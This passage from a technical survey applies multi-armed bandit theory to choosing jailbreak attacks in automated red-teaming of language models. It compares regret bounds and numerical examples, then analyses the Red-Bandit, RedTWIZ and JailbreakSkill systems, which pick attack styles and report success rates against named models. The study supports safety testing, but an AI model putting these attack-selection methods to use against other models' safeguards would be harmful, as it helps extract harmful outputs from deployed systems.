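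With accurate estimates, the algorithm must make at least 400 ln t probes of A1 and 100 ln t of B1. It cannot meet both requirements until it has made about 4,170 probes, so it spends all of a 1,000-probe campaign exploring. This need not lose many successes, because most of the exploration can be probes of A1. The loss depends on which attack the algorithm probes first, which the pseudocode doesn't specify. It is about 1 success if the algorithm always takes A1 first and 138 if it always takes B1 first. Taking A1 first works well here only because the best attack is in family A.

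As T grows, the ratio of regret to ln T rises to at most 4α times the value of the linear program. In the example, this upper bound is just over 20, compared with the lower bound of 2.5. Wu and colleagues call this asymptotically optimal because the factor of 4α is the same for every problem. UCB-N and UCB-LP have no such guarantee.

The finite-time bound is much weaker. One of its terms accounts for rounds in which the estimates are off by more than some margin. In the example, this margin must be below 0.05, or A1 and A2 could appear tied. At T = 1,000, this term alone is more than 7,800 lost successes, even with the fastest exploration schedule the theorem allows. Marinov and colleagues note that such terms can dominate the bound for any reasonable horizon.

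### Eliminating attacks

The second algorithm of Wu and colleagues keeps a list of candidates for the best attack and works in rounds, without solving the linear program. In each round, it spreads its probes over the graph so that the candidate with the fewest new observations gets as many as possible. It then computes a confidence interval for each candidate and drops any whose upper limit is below another candidate's lower limit.

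In the first round, all six attacks are candidates. Splitting the probes equally between the two families gives the most even coverage. For example, one probe of A1 and one of B1 produce one observation of every attack. Every later round is the same until the intervals are narrow enough to drop an attack.

That takes a long time. Each interval extends on either side of the average by

σ √(2 ln(8K²r³/δ) / n),

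where r is the round, n is the number of observations, and δ is the allowed probability of failure. Suppose δ is 1/1,000. After 100 rounds the margin is 0.36, so B3's interval still overlaps A1's even though their averages are 0.40 apart. In the idealised run the algorithm drops B3 after about 760 probes and would drop B2 after about 1,440 and B1 after about 3,500.

The coverage rule also does not distinguish between members of a family, as in UCB-LP. The algorithm loses 100 successes in 1,000 probes if it always picks A1 and B1, and about 290 if it picks A3 and B3 for as long as it can. A team that chose attacks at random would expect to lose 200.

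The design makes more sense when testing an attack doesn't reveal its own outcome. In the earlier example, only the rehearsal R reveals the outcomes of attack C. R never succeeds, so the algorithm eventually drops it as a candidate, but it can still use R to learn about C. The cap on how often it does so grows as t^(2/3), and for C and R it is about 63 observations after 1,000 probes. This is how the algorithm achieves the T^(2/3) rate for weakly observable graphs, up to logarithmic factors.

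He and Zhang (2022), in *Improved Algorithms for Bandit with Graph Feedback via Regret Decomposition*, later showed that the number of weakly observable attacks, h, matters more here than the size of the library. For large enough T, their algorithm's regret is at most 9(4h)^(1/3)T^(2/3), even if an adversary chooses the outcomes.

### Loose guarantees and slow algorithms

Wu and colleagues' Theorem 8 bounds the regret of the elimination algorithm for every possible set of means. When every attack is strongly observable, the regret is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

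2KD + 80σ √(αT × 6 ln K × ln(2KT/δ)),

where α is again the independence number. For the two families, with T = 1,000 and δ = 1/1,000, this is about 23,700 lost successes. No learner can lose more than 1,000 successes in 1,000 probes, and in the example even the worst attack loses only 400. The bound falls below T only after about a million probes.

| Algorithm | Lost successes in the idealised run | Proven bound at T = 1,000 |
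|---|---|---|
| UCB-N | 26 | 1,360 |
| Estimating the linear program | 1 to 138 | more than 7,800 |
| Eliminating attacks | 100 to 290 | 23,700 |

All three bounds are too loose to be useful for a campaign of this length, but that doesn't mean the algorithms perform badly. UCB-N's regret is about a fiftieth of its bound. The bounds are loose because the proofs have to cover unlucky data, and each step in a proof can loosen the bound by a constant factor.

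The elimination algorithm has a loose guarantee and is also slow to drop attacks. Its intervals are wide because they must hold for every attack in every round at once, which puts a logarithm of about 30 under the square root. Narrower intervals would drop attacks sooner, but the same proof would not cover them. A team choosing between algorithms would learn more from simulating them on plausible success rates than from comparing their guarantees.

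Wu and colleagues had no algorithm that achieved both the instance-dependent and the minimax lower bound. Marinov and colleagues later came closer with an algorithm that also halves a target gap in each phase, but solves a version of the linear program using the gaps estimated so far. Its regret is within a constant factor of the linear program's value times ln T, plus a fixed amount of regret that any algorithm must incur for some set of means close to the true one.

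### Links of unequal quality

Both of Wu and colleagues' algorithms require every side observation to be as precise as a direct one. Atsidakou and colleagues removed this restriction. Their estimate for an attack is the average of its observations, weighted by one divided by each observation's variance. Suppose B1 has three direct observations, each with variance 1/4, and eight side observations, each with variance 1. One of the direct observations is a success, and the side observations average 0.25. The direct observations have a weight of 4 each, or 12 in total, and the side observations have a weight of 1 each, or 8 in total. The estimate is (12 × 0.333 + 8 × 0.25)/20 = 0.30.

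With a total weight of 20, the standard error is 1/√20, or 0.22. It would be 0.27 if the team weighted all eleven observations equally, and 0.29 if it ignored the side observations.

This makes the proof harder. The standard argument for a confidence interval sums the chance of error over every number of observations an attack might have. With six sources of different precision, there are about 8.4 trillion possible combinations of counts after 999 probes. Atsidakou and colleagues instead group the total weights into ranges, each twice as wide as the last, and need only ten ranges.

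The algorithm resembles Wu and colleagues' first one. It uses the attack that looks best so far if the weighted counts satisfy the estimated linear program. If some attack's total weight is too small, it makes the probe that gives the most precise information about that attack. Otherwise it follows the program's solution. The authors describe it as the first asymptotically optimal algorithm for arbitrary variances, again up to a constant factor, here more than 16.

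To see the effect of weaker links, suppose that direct observations in the two-family example still have a variance of 1/4, but side observations within a family now have a variance of 1. As before, an attack with gap d needs a total weight of 2/d² per unit of ln T.

In family A, the largest required weight is 200, for A2. Each probe of A1 now adds only 1 to that weight, so A1 needs 200 probes per unit of ln T, which add no regret. In family B, B1 requires a weight of 50 and B2 requires 22.2. The combination with the least regret is 11.9 probes of B1 and 2.6 of B2, because learning about B2 by probing only B1 would take too many probes. The regret coefficient is 11.9 × 0.20 + 2.6 × 0.30, or about 3.15, compared with 2.5 when all observations were equally precise.

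A rise of a quarter looks modest, but at T = 1,000 the plan contains about 1,380 probes of A1 and another 100 in family B. It does not fit into the campaign. To meet the same requirements with 1,000 probes, the team would have to test A2 directly:

| Attack | Probes in the unrestricted plan | Probes when the total is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1,382 | 740 |
| A2 | 0 | 160 |
| B1 | 82 | 82 |
| B2 | 18 | 18 |
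| Lost successes | 22 | 38 |

The unrestricted plan first fits at about 1,580 probes. The algorithm multiplies its requirements by more than 16, so even with accurate estimates it would not start to exploit before about 36,000 probes.

### When the best attack depends on the request

So far we have assumed that each attack has a single success rate. In practice, the best attack may depend on the type of request. Contextual bandit algorithms handle this by using a description of the request, called the context, to choose an attack.

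*Practical Contextual Bandits with Feedback Graphs* (Zhang, Vrousgou and colleagues, 2023) combines contexts with a graph that the learner sees before each choice. Its algorithm, SquareCB.G, uses a prediction model to estimate how each option will do in the current context, then solves a small optimisation problem to set the probability of choosing each option. These probabilities are meant to ensure that if the predictions are wrong enough to cause a large loss, the options likely to be chosen will also reveal the error. The algorithm then updates the prediction model with every outcome it observes.

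For example, if choosing an option reveals the results of all the others but not its own, SquareCB.G needs only the two options with the best predictions. Choosing the favourite reveals every other option's result, and occasionally choosing the runner-up reveals the favourite's. If their predictions differ by 0.10 and the exploration parameter is 100, SquareCB.G chooses the runner-up with probability 1/(2 + 100 × 0.10), or about 8%.

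For strongly observable graphs, regret still grows as √(αT), multiplied by a factor that depends on how hard the outcomes are to predict. In a simulated stock-ordering problem where α was 1, SquareCB.G did about equally well with 101, 301 and 501 options. A version that received the same observations but did not use the graph in its choice rule did worse as the number of options grew.

Wen, Han and Zhou (2024), in *Stochastic contextual bandits with graph feedback*, assume that a choice reveals its neighbours' outcomes in every context, not only the current one. With many contexts and a long enough horizon, regret then depends on the size of the largest acyclic set of options instead of the independence number. A set is acyclic if the arrows among its options form no cycle, ignoring arrows from an option to itself.

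If all arrows run both ways, as in the two families, this number equals α and the regret is unchanged. But suppose six attacks form a ranking in which each reveals itself and all those below it. The independence number is 1, because any two attacks are linked, while the largest set without a cycle contains all six. The regret rises from about √T to √(6T) because different requests can have different best attacks. If the low-ranked attacks matter for early requests and the high-ranked ones for later requests, what the learner finds out early does not help later.

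*Nearly Tight Bounds for Cross-Learning Contextual Bandits with Graphical Feedback* (2025) studies the same type of feedback when an adversary fixes the losses in advance and the contexts arrive at random. Both papers assume that trying an action in one context reveals its loss in every other context. This rarely holds in red-teaming, since running A1 on one request does not show what it would have done on all the others.

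*Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing* (Sridhar, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) studies a situation closer to a red team's. A router chooses which language model should answer each query and sees only that model's result. A predictor trained on past data supplies guesses, called surrogate rewards, for related models.

Their first algorithm adds these guesses to the real outcomes. If each round produces m guesses, K/(m + 1) replaces the number of options K in the regret bound. For six attacks and guesses about the two other family members, this is 6/3 = 2, the same as the independence number of the two families. The bound also gains a second term, ε√(TK²/(m + 1)), where ε is the largest random error in a guess. Ignoring constants, logarithms and the dimension of the context, the guesses reduce the first term from 77 to 45 at T = 1,000, and the second term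 adds 110ε. The guesses therefore lower the bound only when ε is below about 0.3.

The algorithm can also correct guesses that are consistently biased, such as A1's outcomes used as guesses for A3. It estimates the bias by comparing the guesses with its own predictions for A3, then subtracts the bias from the guesses. The analysis assumes that the bias is the same for every query and that each option always has some minimum chance of being chosen. In red-teaming, the first assumption would fail if A1 and A3 had similar success rates on some requests and very different ones on others.

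Because poor guesses can make the first algorithm worse than an ordinary bandit, Sridhar and colleagues also propose a second algorithm. It runs the first alongside an ordinary contextual bandit that ignores the guesses, and gives more weight to whichever has been doing better. Its regret is of the same order as the lower of their two regrets. On routing benchmarks, they report better trade-offs between accuracy and cost than with standard contextual bandits.

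## Hidden, random and wrong feedback graphs

Most algorithms for a known graph use it to choose the next probe, but a red team may not have such a graph. The team may find out what a probe reveals only after making it, a link may work on some requests and not others, or the team may believe in a link that is wrong. Missing and unreliable links do limited damage as long as they appear and disappear independently of the attacks' outcomes, but a wrong link can cause losses that grow throughout the campaign.

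### Learning without seeing the graph

*Online Learning with Feedback Graphs Without the Graphs* (Cohen, Hazan and Koren, 2016) studies a learner that sees the outcomes its own probe reveals but never the rest of the graph, which may change every round. If the learner probes A2 and sees outcomes for A1, A2 and A3, it knows that A2 was linked to all three in that round, but not which outcomes a probe of B1 would have revealed.

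When the links are independent of the outcomes, this hardly affects how fast regret grows. Cohen and colleagues' algorithm collects samples in passes. In each pass, the learner lists all the attacks still in contention, probes one at random, and crosses off every attack whose outcome it sees. It repeats this until the list is empty. On average, each probe reveals at least a fraction 1/(2α) of the remaining list, where α is the largest independence number among the graphs. A pass therefore takes at most 10α ln K probes on average. After enough passes, the learner drops the attacks that trail the best one by too much, then starts again with a stricter threshold.

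The regret grows as √(αT), up to logarithmic factors, the same rate as for a known graph. The proof does not require Gaussian noise and allows the outcomes of different attacks to be correlated within a round.

The algorithm drops weak attacks far too slowly for a short campaign. In the two-family example, a pass always takes two probes. With T = 1,000, the first phase takes 301 passes, or 602 probes, and the learner then drops only attacks that trail the best one by more than 0.50. In an idealised run no attack trails by that much, and the next phase would take another 1,203 passes, so the learner chooses at random for the whole campaign and loses about 200 successes.

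UCB-N would do much better here. It uses only the observations it receives, so hiding the graph doesn't affect it, and it still loses 26 successes in the idealised run.

### When the outcome decides what the team sees

Cohen and colleagues give an example in which the links do depend on the outcomes. An online shop posts a price and sees whether the customer buys. A customer who buys would also have bought at any lower price, so after a sale the shop knows the outcome at every lower price too.

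Something similar can happen in red-teaming. Suppose A3 is a weaker version of A1 and fails whenever A1 fails. Each failure of A1 then reveals a failure of A3, but a success reveals nothing about A3. In 100 probes of A1, the team can expect 50 side observations of A3. All are correct, but all are failures, so their average is 0, although A3's success rate is 0.30. Probing A3 produces the opposite error. Each success of A3 reveals a success of A1, so A1 appears to always work.

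This is a form of selection bias. Huang and Wu (2023), in *Robustly Improving Bandit Algorithms with Confounded and Selection Biased Offline Data*, warn that blindly fitting a model to such data can make later learning worse. They derive a range for each arm that contains its true mean. In the example, A1's failures show that A3 fails at least half the time, so A3's success rate is between 0 and 0.50. This range rules out A3 being better than A1, but it does not show how much worse A3 is.

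Cohen and colleagues also construct a case in which such ranges are useless. The learner has to find the one attack that is slightly better than all the others. Suppose, for illustration, that the best attack succeeds 60% of the time and the others 50%. When the learner tests a different attack, it sees an ordinary attack's outcome with probability 0.8, whether that attack succeeds or fails. Under the same condition, it sees all of the best attack's failures but only two thirds of its successes.

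| Attack not probed | Success seen | Failure seen | Nothing seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.50 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0.50 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Best | 0.60 × 2/3 = 0.40 | 0.40 × 1 = 0.40 | 0.20 |

The side observations and the gaps in them look the same for every attack, so the learner can recognise the best attack only by probing it directly, as it would with no links. Cohen and colleagues prove that the worst-case regret is then at least √(KT)/32 when T is at least K². The side observations don't help here, even though the graphs have many links and their independence number is almost never above 9. With 70 attacks, a learner that could trust the side observations would improve on √(KT) by a factor of at least √(70/9), or about 2.8, ignoring logarithms.

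The success rates in this construction stay fixed. The damage comes entirely from the dependence between an attack's outcome and the chance of seeing it.

The problem is worse if the team sometimes misses the outcome of its own probe. In another of Cohen and colleagues' examples, one option always pays 0.5. The other succeeds either 62.5% of the time, with two fifths of its successes unseen, or 37.5% of the time, with two fifths of its failures unseen. In both cases, whichever option it chooses, the learner sees the uncertain option succeed in 37.5% of rounds, fail in 37.5% and sees nothing in 25%. It cannot tell the two cases apart however much data it collects, so every learner loses at least T/16 in the worst case, or about 62 successes in 1,000 probes. A red team could face this problem if its judge leaves some responses unscored, and harmful ones more often.

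### Links that work some of the time

Links that fail by chance are much less harmful. In *Learning on the Edge* (Esposito, van der Hoeven and colleagues, 2022), each link has its own fixed probability of working in any round. The learner does not know these probabilities, and an adversary may fix all the outcomes in advance. Side observations remain useful because the adversary cannot make whether a link works depend on the outcome in that round.

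The learner must decide which links work often enough to rely on. Suppose that a probe always reveals its own outcome, reveals the outcome of each other attack in its family half the time, and reveals that of each attack in the other family 5% of the time. If the learner ignores links that work with probability below ε, the regret grows as √((α/ε)T), where α is the independence number of the remaining graph.

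| Links the learner uses | Threshold ε | α | α/ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own outcome only | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Also within the family | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| All | 0.05 | 1 | 20 |

The best choice is to use the family links and ignore the rare ones. If the family links worked less than a third of the time, α/ε would be above 6, and the guarantee would be better without them.

Esposito and colleagues' algorithm, EdgeCatcher, finds the threshold from data. It first probes all the attacks in rotation and records how often each link works. It stops this phase when the number of probes reaches the regret it could guarantee with the links found so far. It then repeats each chosen attack for a block of probes, long enough for every reliable link to work at least once. It averages the results from each block and passes the average, as one observation, to an algorithm that assumes a fixed graph. Its regret matches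 the lower bound for this setting, up to logarithmic factors.

EdgeCatcher's constants are large, as are those of Cohen and colleagues' algorithm. It accepts a link only if the link's observed frequency is at least 60 ln(KT) divided by the number of rotations. With six attacks and T = 1,000, it would need 522 rotations, or 3,132 probes, to accept even a link that always works. A block for links that work half the time would take about 70 probes of the same attack.

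*Online Learning with Uncertain Feedback Graphs* (Ghari and Shen, 2021) uses a similar approach when the learner knows which links are possible but not how often they work. The learner tries every option a set number of times and then uses the estimated frequencies. One of the paper's examples shows how easily independence can fail. A shop offers a discount on one brand of shirt, and the size a customer buys reveals whether they would want another brand. If the customer buys nothing, the shop learns nothing about the other brand. Whether the observation arrives therefore depends on the customer's preferences, and a single probability for the link does not capture this dependence.

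If the probabilities keep changing, the learner can't estimate them from past frequencies. *Online learning with Erdős-Rényi side-observation graphs* (Kocák, Neu and Valko, 2016, posted online in 2026) considers the case where every attack the learner did not probe reveals its outcome with the same probability r, which may change each round. Its algorithm, Exp3-Res, uses only the current round to estimate how rare observations are. Roughly, it goes through the other attacks in random order and counts how many it has to check before it finds one whose outcome it saw. A high count means observations are rare, so each one should get more weight.

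With a constant r, regret grows as √(T/r), up to logarithmic factors, if r is at least ln T/(2(K − 1)). At T = 1,000, this minimum is 5% for 70 attacks but 69% for six. If 70 attacks each reveal their outcome 10% of the time, the formula gives 100 lost successes, compared with 265 for √(KT). When r is below about 1/K, a team does better by ignoring side observations.

### Links that carry a weaker signal

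A link can also work every time but give a noisy reading. *Online learning with noisy side observations* (2016), by the same three researchers, gives each link a weight s between 0 and 1. The learner observes s times the outcome plus (1 − s) times noise that averages to zero, so a weight of 1 gives a perfect observation and 0 gives only noise.

Here the regret depends on the effective independence number, which is the smallest value of α/ε² over all thresholds ε, where α is now computed using only links with a weight of at least ε. If the family links have a weight of 0.8, this is 2/0.64, or about 3.1. With a weight of 0.5, using the links gives 8 and ignoring them gives 6, so the effective number is 6 and the links do not improve the guarantee. Links that instead deliver a perfect observation half the time lower the number to 4. They help more because losing half of the observations only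 doubles the number of probes needed, while halving the strength of the signal means that the learner needs about four times as many observations.

Kocák and colleagues' algorithm, Exp3-WIX, gives weaker observations less weight, so it doesn't need a threshold. They tested it on 25 simulated options in a grid, where the signal between two options weakened with distance. Over 5,000 rounds it did consistently well, and clearly better than a bandit algorithm that ignored side observations. Versions with a threshold did well only when the threshold was moderate, and the value that the theory recommends did not work well.

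One of these versions, which treated every link above the threshold as perfect, also did well despite the bias. This offers a red team limited reassurance, because under this noise model an uncorrected observation pulls an option's estimated loss towards zero, not towards the success rate of a different attack.

### Links with a fixed error

In the models of random and noisy links, the learner can still obtain side observations that are right on average, but a team that infers A3's chances of success from A1's results can't assume its inferences are. *Breaking the T^(3/4) Barrier for Regret Minimization With Bi-Dimensional CDFs* (Castiglioni, Lunghi and Marchesi, 2026) analyses a model closer to this situation. The paper is mainly about setting prices, but one part covers feedback graphs with "misspecified" rewards in general.

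In this model, a probe produces only its own outcome. For each link, the learner has a formula that converts this outcome into an estimate for the neighbouring option, and the formula may be wrong by up to ε. For example, a team might believe that A3's success rate is 0.20 below A1's, and subtract 0.20 from every result of A1 to estimate A3. If the true difference could be anything from 0.10 to 0.30, ε is 0.10.

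The algorithm, a variant of UCB, averages the direct and converted results for each attack, then adds the usual bonus plus ε. The added ε keeps a good attack in contention if its links understate its success rate by no more than ε. Up to logarithmic factors, the regret is √(αT) + εT.

The second term grows in proportion to the campaign length T, so links of a given quality become less useful as T increases. The table shows how accurate the family links must be to improve on having no links, ignoring constants and logarithms.

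| Probes | No links, √(6T) | Exact links, √(2T) | Largest useful error ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24 | 14 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 77 | 45 | 0.033 |
| 10,000 | 245 | 141 | 0.010 |

Losses grow this way because the algorithm keeps mixing converted results with direct ones and never reduces the allowance. A team could avoid this by using a learner that relies on direct results once it has enough of them, which would eventually do as well as an ordinary bandit algorithm.

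### What an inexact link is worth

The number of direct probes needed depends on the size of the link's error. Suppose a link always misstates an attack's success rate by 0.10, and individual outcomes have a variance of 0.25. The average of 25 direct probes has a standard error of √(0.25/25) = 0.10, so it is about as accurate as an unlimited number of indirect observations. With fewer indirect observations, random noise adds to the fixed error, and fewer than 25 direct probes are enough to match them.

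| Indirect observations | Direct probes with the same typical error |
|---|---|
| 10 | 7 |
| 25 | 12.5 |
| 100 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 24.4 |
| No limit | 25 |

The limit is the variance divided by the square of the error, which gives 100 direct probes for an error of 0.05 and about 6 for an error of 0.20. Whether that is useful also depends on the gap between the attacks. With an error of 0.10, the team cannot tell A1 from A2, which are 0.10 apart, but it can still rule out B3, which is 0.40 behind.

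A team that knows the typical size of a link's error can combine the link with direct results by treating it as 25 extra probes. After 25 direct probes, the link and the direct results get equal weight, and the typical error falls from 0.10 to 0.07. After 475 direct probes, the link's weight is 5%. Inexact links are therefore most useful when the library is large compared with the budget. If a team spreads 1,000 probes over 70 attacks, each attack gets about 14, and an indirect estimate with a typical error of 0.10 is more precise than an estimate from those 14 probes.

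This only works if the team has some idea of how wrong the link could be. *Online Bandits with (Biased) Offline Data* (2024) studies a related problem where the learner starts with old records that may no longer be accurate. Its policy, MIN-UCB, also requires an upper bound on how far off each arm's old data might be.

Without a realistic bound, the losses can continue indefinitely. Suppose B3 is the best attack, with a true success rate of 0.60, but the team judges it by the results of B1 and B2, which have success rates of 0.30 and 0.20. The team therefore drops the whole family and settles on A1, losing 0.10 successes per probe, or 1,000 over 10,000 probes. Adding an allowance of 0.10 would not help, because the estimate for B3 based on B1 would be at most about 0.40, still below A1's rate.

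*On Mitigating Affinity Bias through Bandits with Evolving Biased Feedback* (2025) proves that ordinary UCB can fail in this way. In an example with two arms whose true success rates are 0.9 and 0.8, UCB loses at least 0.098 per round, almost the entire 0.1 gap between the arms, in any campaign of 16,207 rounds or more. The learner's direct observations are also biased here, so playing the better arm more often would not necessarily reveal the mistake.

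A red team can at least probe B3 directly, for example by testing each of the six attacks 25 times before it trusts any links. If B3's success rate is 0.10, as in the original table, the team gets 30 fewer successes than if it had used A1 throughout. If the rate is 0.60 and the team uses B3 for every remaining probe, it gets about 68 more successes in a campaign of 1,000 probes and 968 more in one of 10,000. The tests are worthwhile if the chance that B3's rate is 0.60 rather than 0.10 is above 31% in the shorter campaign, or above 3% in the longer one.

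Measuring the links first and using them afterwards, as EdgeCatcher does, doesn't help a team that has to measure each link's error. To measure the error of a link from A1 to A3, the team has to run A3. Even if it already knows A1's success rate exactly, it needs 25 direct probes of A3 to estimate the difference with a standard error of 0.10. The same probes estimate A3's own success rate just as precisely, so the link adds nothing. EdgeCatcher avoids this problem because it only has to record whether an observation arrived.

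Castiglioni and colleagues avoid this problem because, in their application, the chance of a trade at every combination of prices depends on a single distribution of what buyers and sellers will accept. They can estimate every difference they need to within an error of ε using about 1/ε³ queries, ignoring logarithms, however many price combinations there are. An error of 0.10 takes about 1,000 queries. Attacks on a language model have no known structure of this kind.

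A red team therefore has to get its links from outside the current campaign. It could use results from earlier targets, but a new defence can change both the attacks' success rates and their ranking. It could also infer links from the attacks' text, as *Adaptive Instruction Composition* does, but textual similarity puts no upper bound on how much two attacks' success rates differ.

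## Red-Bandit and RedTWIZ: attack styles treated as unrelated

A red team that cannot reliably link attacks to one another can treat each one as a separate arm and learn about it only by using it. *Red-Bandit*, published at the ACL 2026 conference, does this with ten attack styles, including slang, role play and historical scenarios. It trains a separate attacker model for each style and rewards it for writing prompts that a safety classifier, Llama Guard, labels unsafe. During an attack, a bandit algorithm chooses which attacker writes the next prompt. The payoff is 1 if a smaller version of Llama Guard labels the target's response unsafe and 0 otherwise.

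The developers tried two selection rules, UCB and epsilon-greedy. Epsilon-greedy picks a random attack style 10% of the time and otherwise picks the style with the best average.

### One attempt or ten

The main test used about 104 harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark. The researchers scored success by keyword matching: any response without a phrase from a list of typical refusals counted, even if it was evasive. The learner never saw this score, since its payoffs came from Llama Guard. Success@K is the share of requests for which at least one of up to K attempts succeeds. The results for GPT-4o were as follows, with a last column added to show what ten independent attempts at the Success@1 rate would achieve:

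| Method | Success@1 | Success@10 | Ten independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 29.8% | 93.3% | 97% |
| Epsilon-greedy | 36.6% | 85.6% | 99% |
| Atoxia | 48.2% | 82.4% | 99.9% |

Atoxia is an attacker that learns before the campaign and does not adapt to the target. The researchers took its figures from the Atoxia paper.

The other targets show a similar pattern. With one attempt, UCB did worse than epsilon-greedy on five of the six models, although no single difference is much larger than the standard error for 104 requests. With ten attempts, UCB matched or beat epsilon-greedy on five of the six models and beat Atoxia on all six.

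UCB's formula predicts its poor start. *Red-Bandit* uses the common bonus √(2 ln t / n), so after 100 attempts, a style tried ten times gets a bonus of 0.96. Success rates cannot differ by more than 1, so the bonus dominates the choice. If one style succeeded 60% of the time and the other nine 30%, UCB would try the best style in only about 19 of the 104 attempts.

Most of the improvement at ten attempts comes from having more attempts, as the last column shows. UCB scores 4 points below that column, epsilon-greedy 13 and Atoxia 17. This is probably because a style that has failed on a request tends to fail on it again, so switching styles helps. UCB's slow learning would then help its Success@10, even though it increases regret.

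A second test weakens this explanation. On 200 requests from another benchmark, HarmBench, with a trained classifier as the judge, UCB did worse than epsilon-greedy on five of six targets after ten attempts. Only one of these differences, 51.0% for UCB against 67.5% for epsilon-greedy, is too large to attribute to chance.

The researchers also compared epsilon-greedy with choosing styles at random on Llama 3.1 8B. With one attempt per request, epsilon-greedy raised the success rate from 55.8% to 58.7%, or three more requests out of 104. The gain was larger, from 38.5% to 50.9%, when the attackers had not been trained with reinforcement learning. That training may have made the styles more equally effective, leaving less for a bandit to learn.

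### Two hundred conversations per planner

*RedTWIZ* compares four planners on seven multi-turn attacks. Every run began with 200 conversations that cycled through the attacks. The planner then chose the attacks for another 200, and the RedTWIZ team's own judge models scored the results.

| Target | Round-robin | Epsilon-greedy | UCB | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78% | 85% | 84% | 84% |
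| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29% | 57% | 65.5% | 70.5% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 80% | 85% | 87.5% | 87% |

With 200 conversations per planner, the difference between two planners' success rates has a standard error of 3 to 5 percentage points. On Llama, the three adaptive planners had 170, 168 and 168 successes, differences too small to show that one is better. Their lead over round-robin is also uncertain. The paper's table gives round-robin a total of 156 successes, but its counts for the seven attacks add up to 164, or 82%.

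A planner had little to learn on Llama. Across all four runs, six of the seven attacks succeeded in 80% to 87% of conversations and the seventh in 62%. Always using the best attack would raise round-robin's success rate by only about 6 percentage points. The team would need about 580 conversations per planner to detect a difference of that size four times out of five.

On Claude the choice of attack mattered much more, and every adaptive planner did far better than round-robin. One attack succeeded in 72% of its conversations across the UCB and Thompson sampling runs. Thompson sampling used it in 198 of its 200 conversations, and UCB used it in 136. UCB explored other attacks in the remaining 64 conversations and had 31 successes, about 15 fewer than the first attack would have had.

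Epsilon-greedy scored low on Claude because the team set it to choose attacks at random in 30% of conversations. With that setting, even a planner that knew the best attack from the start would succeed only about 59% of the time, close to the 57% in the table. The comparison therefore partly reflects the planners' settings, and choosing at random less often might have removed most of the gap.

The team chose UCB for the competition because it did well on all three models and kept using a wide range of attacks. The team also added a second planner to choose the type of malicious goal, such as adware or phishing. This planner learned separately for each attack, so success with a goal type under one attack did not affect the estimates under another. Five attacks and ten goal types made 50 combinations, with at most four conversations each on average. UCB chose the ten types almost equally often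 and succeeded in 85% of conversations, compared with 84% for round-robin.

### A learned order for sixteen attacks

Wen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *JailbreakSkill*, measured the value of learning on a larger scale. They tested a library of 16 attacks on eight models, using 520 requests from AdvBench and 400 from HarmBench. For each request, the system tries up to ten different attacks and stops at the first success. It orders them by a UCB score, which it calculates separately for each attack and category of harm.

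The researchers had already run every attack once on every request, so for comparison they replayed those outcomes in random orders to estimate how well a random order would have done. They describe replay only for the random order, which suggests that the UCB results come from live runs. The comparison is still reasonable because neither method uses the same attack twice on a request.

| Benchmark | Success@10, random order | Success@10, UCB | Calls per request, random order | Calls per request, UCB |
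|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 63.9% | 72.0% | 5.98 | 4.14 |
| HarmBench | 60.7% | 68.1% | 6.24 | 4.63 |

UCB ordering added 7 to 8 points and used about 30% fewer calls on AdvBench (about 960 fewer per target) and 26% fewer on HarmBench. The reduction in calls varied widely between targets. On one, the average fell from 6.43 calls to 1.48, while on the most resistant it fell only from 9.53 to 9.12.

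UCB also came close to the library's limit, succeeding on about 70% of requests with at most ten attempts. In the recorded outcomes, at least one of the 16 attacks succeeded on 72.6% of requests. The best single attack for each target and benchmark, chosen with hindsight, succeeded on 54.0%.

This is a much clearer benefit than UCB had in *Red-Bandit*, partly because the system of Wen and colleagues explores less. All three systems use a bonus of the form c√(ln t / n), with different values of c. The table shows the bonus after 100 attempts for an attack tried in ten of them.

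| System | c | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakSkill | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Red-Bandit | 1.41 | 0.96 |
| RedTWIZ | 2 | 1.36 |

The bonuses are only roughly comparable, because JailbreakSkill adds its bonus to an average of graded judge scores instead of yes-or-no outcomes. It also had many more requests to learn from.

A random order is a weak baseline. A stronger one would run all 16 attacks on a small sample of requests, rank them, and keep that order for the rest. Without this comparison, it is unclear how much of the gain required continuous learning. The system also ranks untried attacks first in each category, so it has to try all 16 in a new category before it can repeat any of them there. Using results from related attacks or categories could shorten this phase.

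### What families could have saved

To estimate how much links between styles might have helped *Red-Bandit*, suppose its ten styles form three families, P with two styles, Q with three and R with five. The paper gives no success rates for individual styles, so the rates below are invented. They average 30%, about equal to UCB's Success@1 on GPT-4o.

| Family | Assumed success rates |
|---|---|
| P | 0.50, 0.40 |
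| Q | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 |
| R | 0.30, 0.30, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 |

When each probe reveals an outcome for every style in its family, the asymptotic lower bound of Wu and colleagues is a sum over families. With a variance of σ², each family that does not contain the best style adds 2σ² divided by its smallest gap, and the best style's family adds nothing. Without links between styles, every style below the best adds 2σ² divided by its own gap.

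As before, let the variance be 1/4. Without links, the coefficient of ln T is 24.2. With the families, Q adds 0.5/0.10 = 5 and R adds 0.5/0.20 = 2.5, for a total of 7.5. If all 104 requests used ten attempts, T would be 1,040, and the bound would fall from 168 lost successes to 52. Choosing styles at random would lose 208 successes.

The families also make the exploration plan short enough for the campaign. With them, the linear program requires about 780 probes in total, including those of the best style, compared with about 1,110 for the nine weaker styles alone without them.

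These savings depend on side observations that require no extra queries, which *Red-Bandit* does not have. If it used an extra query for each side observation, the plan of 780 probes would take about 2,170 queries, more than twice the budget.

The learner could instead infer one style's success rate from another's. If that estimate is typically off by 0.10, it is as informative as at most 25 direct attempts. With 1,040 attempts, each style could have about 100 of its own, so the estimate would add little. With one attempt per request, each style gets only about ten, and the estimate could be more informative than the style's own results. The families would therefore be most useful with one attempt per request, the setting where UCB did worst.

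### Whether similar attacks succeed together

Links of this quality require related attacks to have similar success rates, or at least rates that differ by a predictable amount. *RedTWIZ* provides some evidence on this, because its seven attacks include two natural pairs of related attacks.

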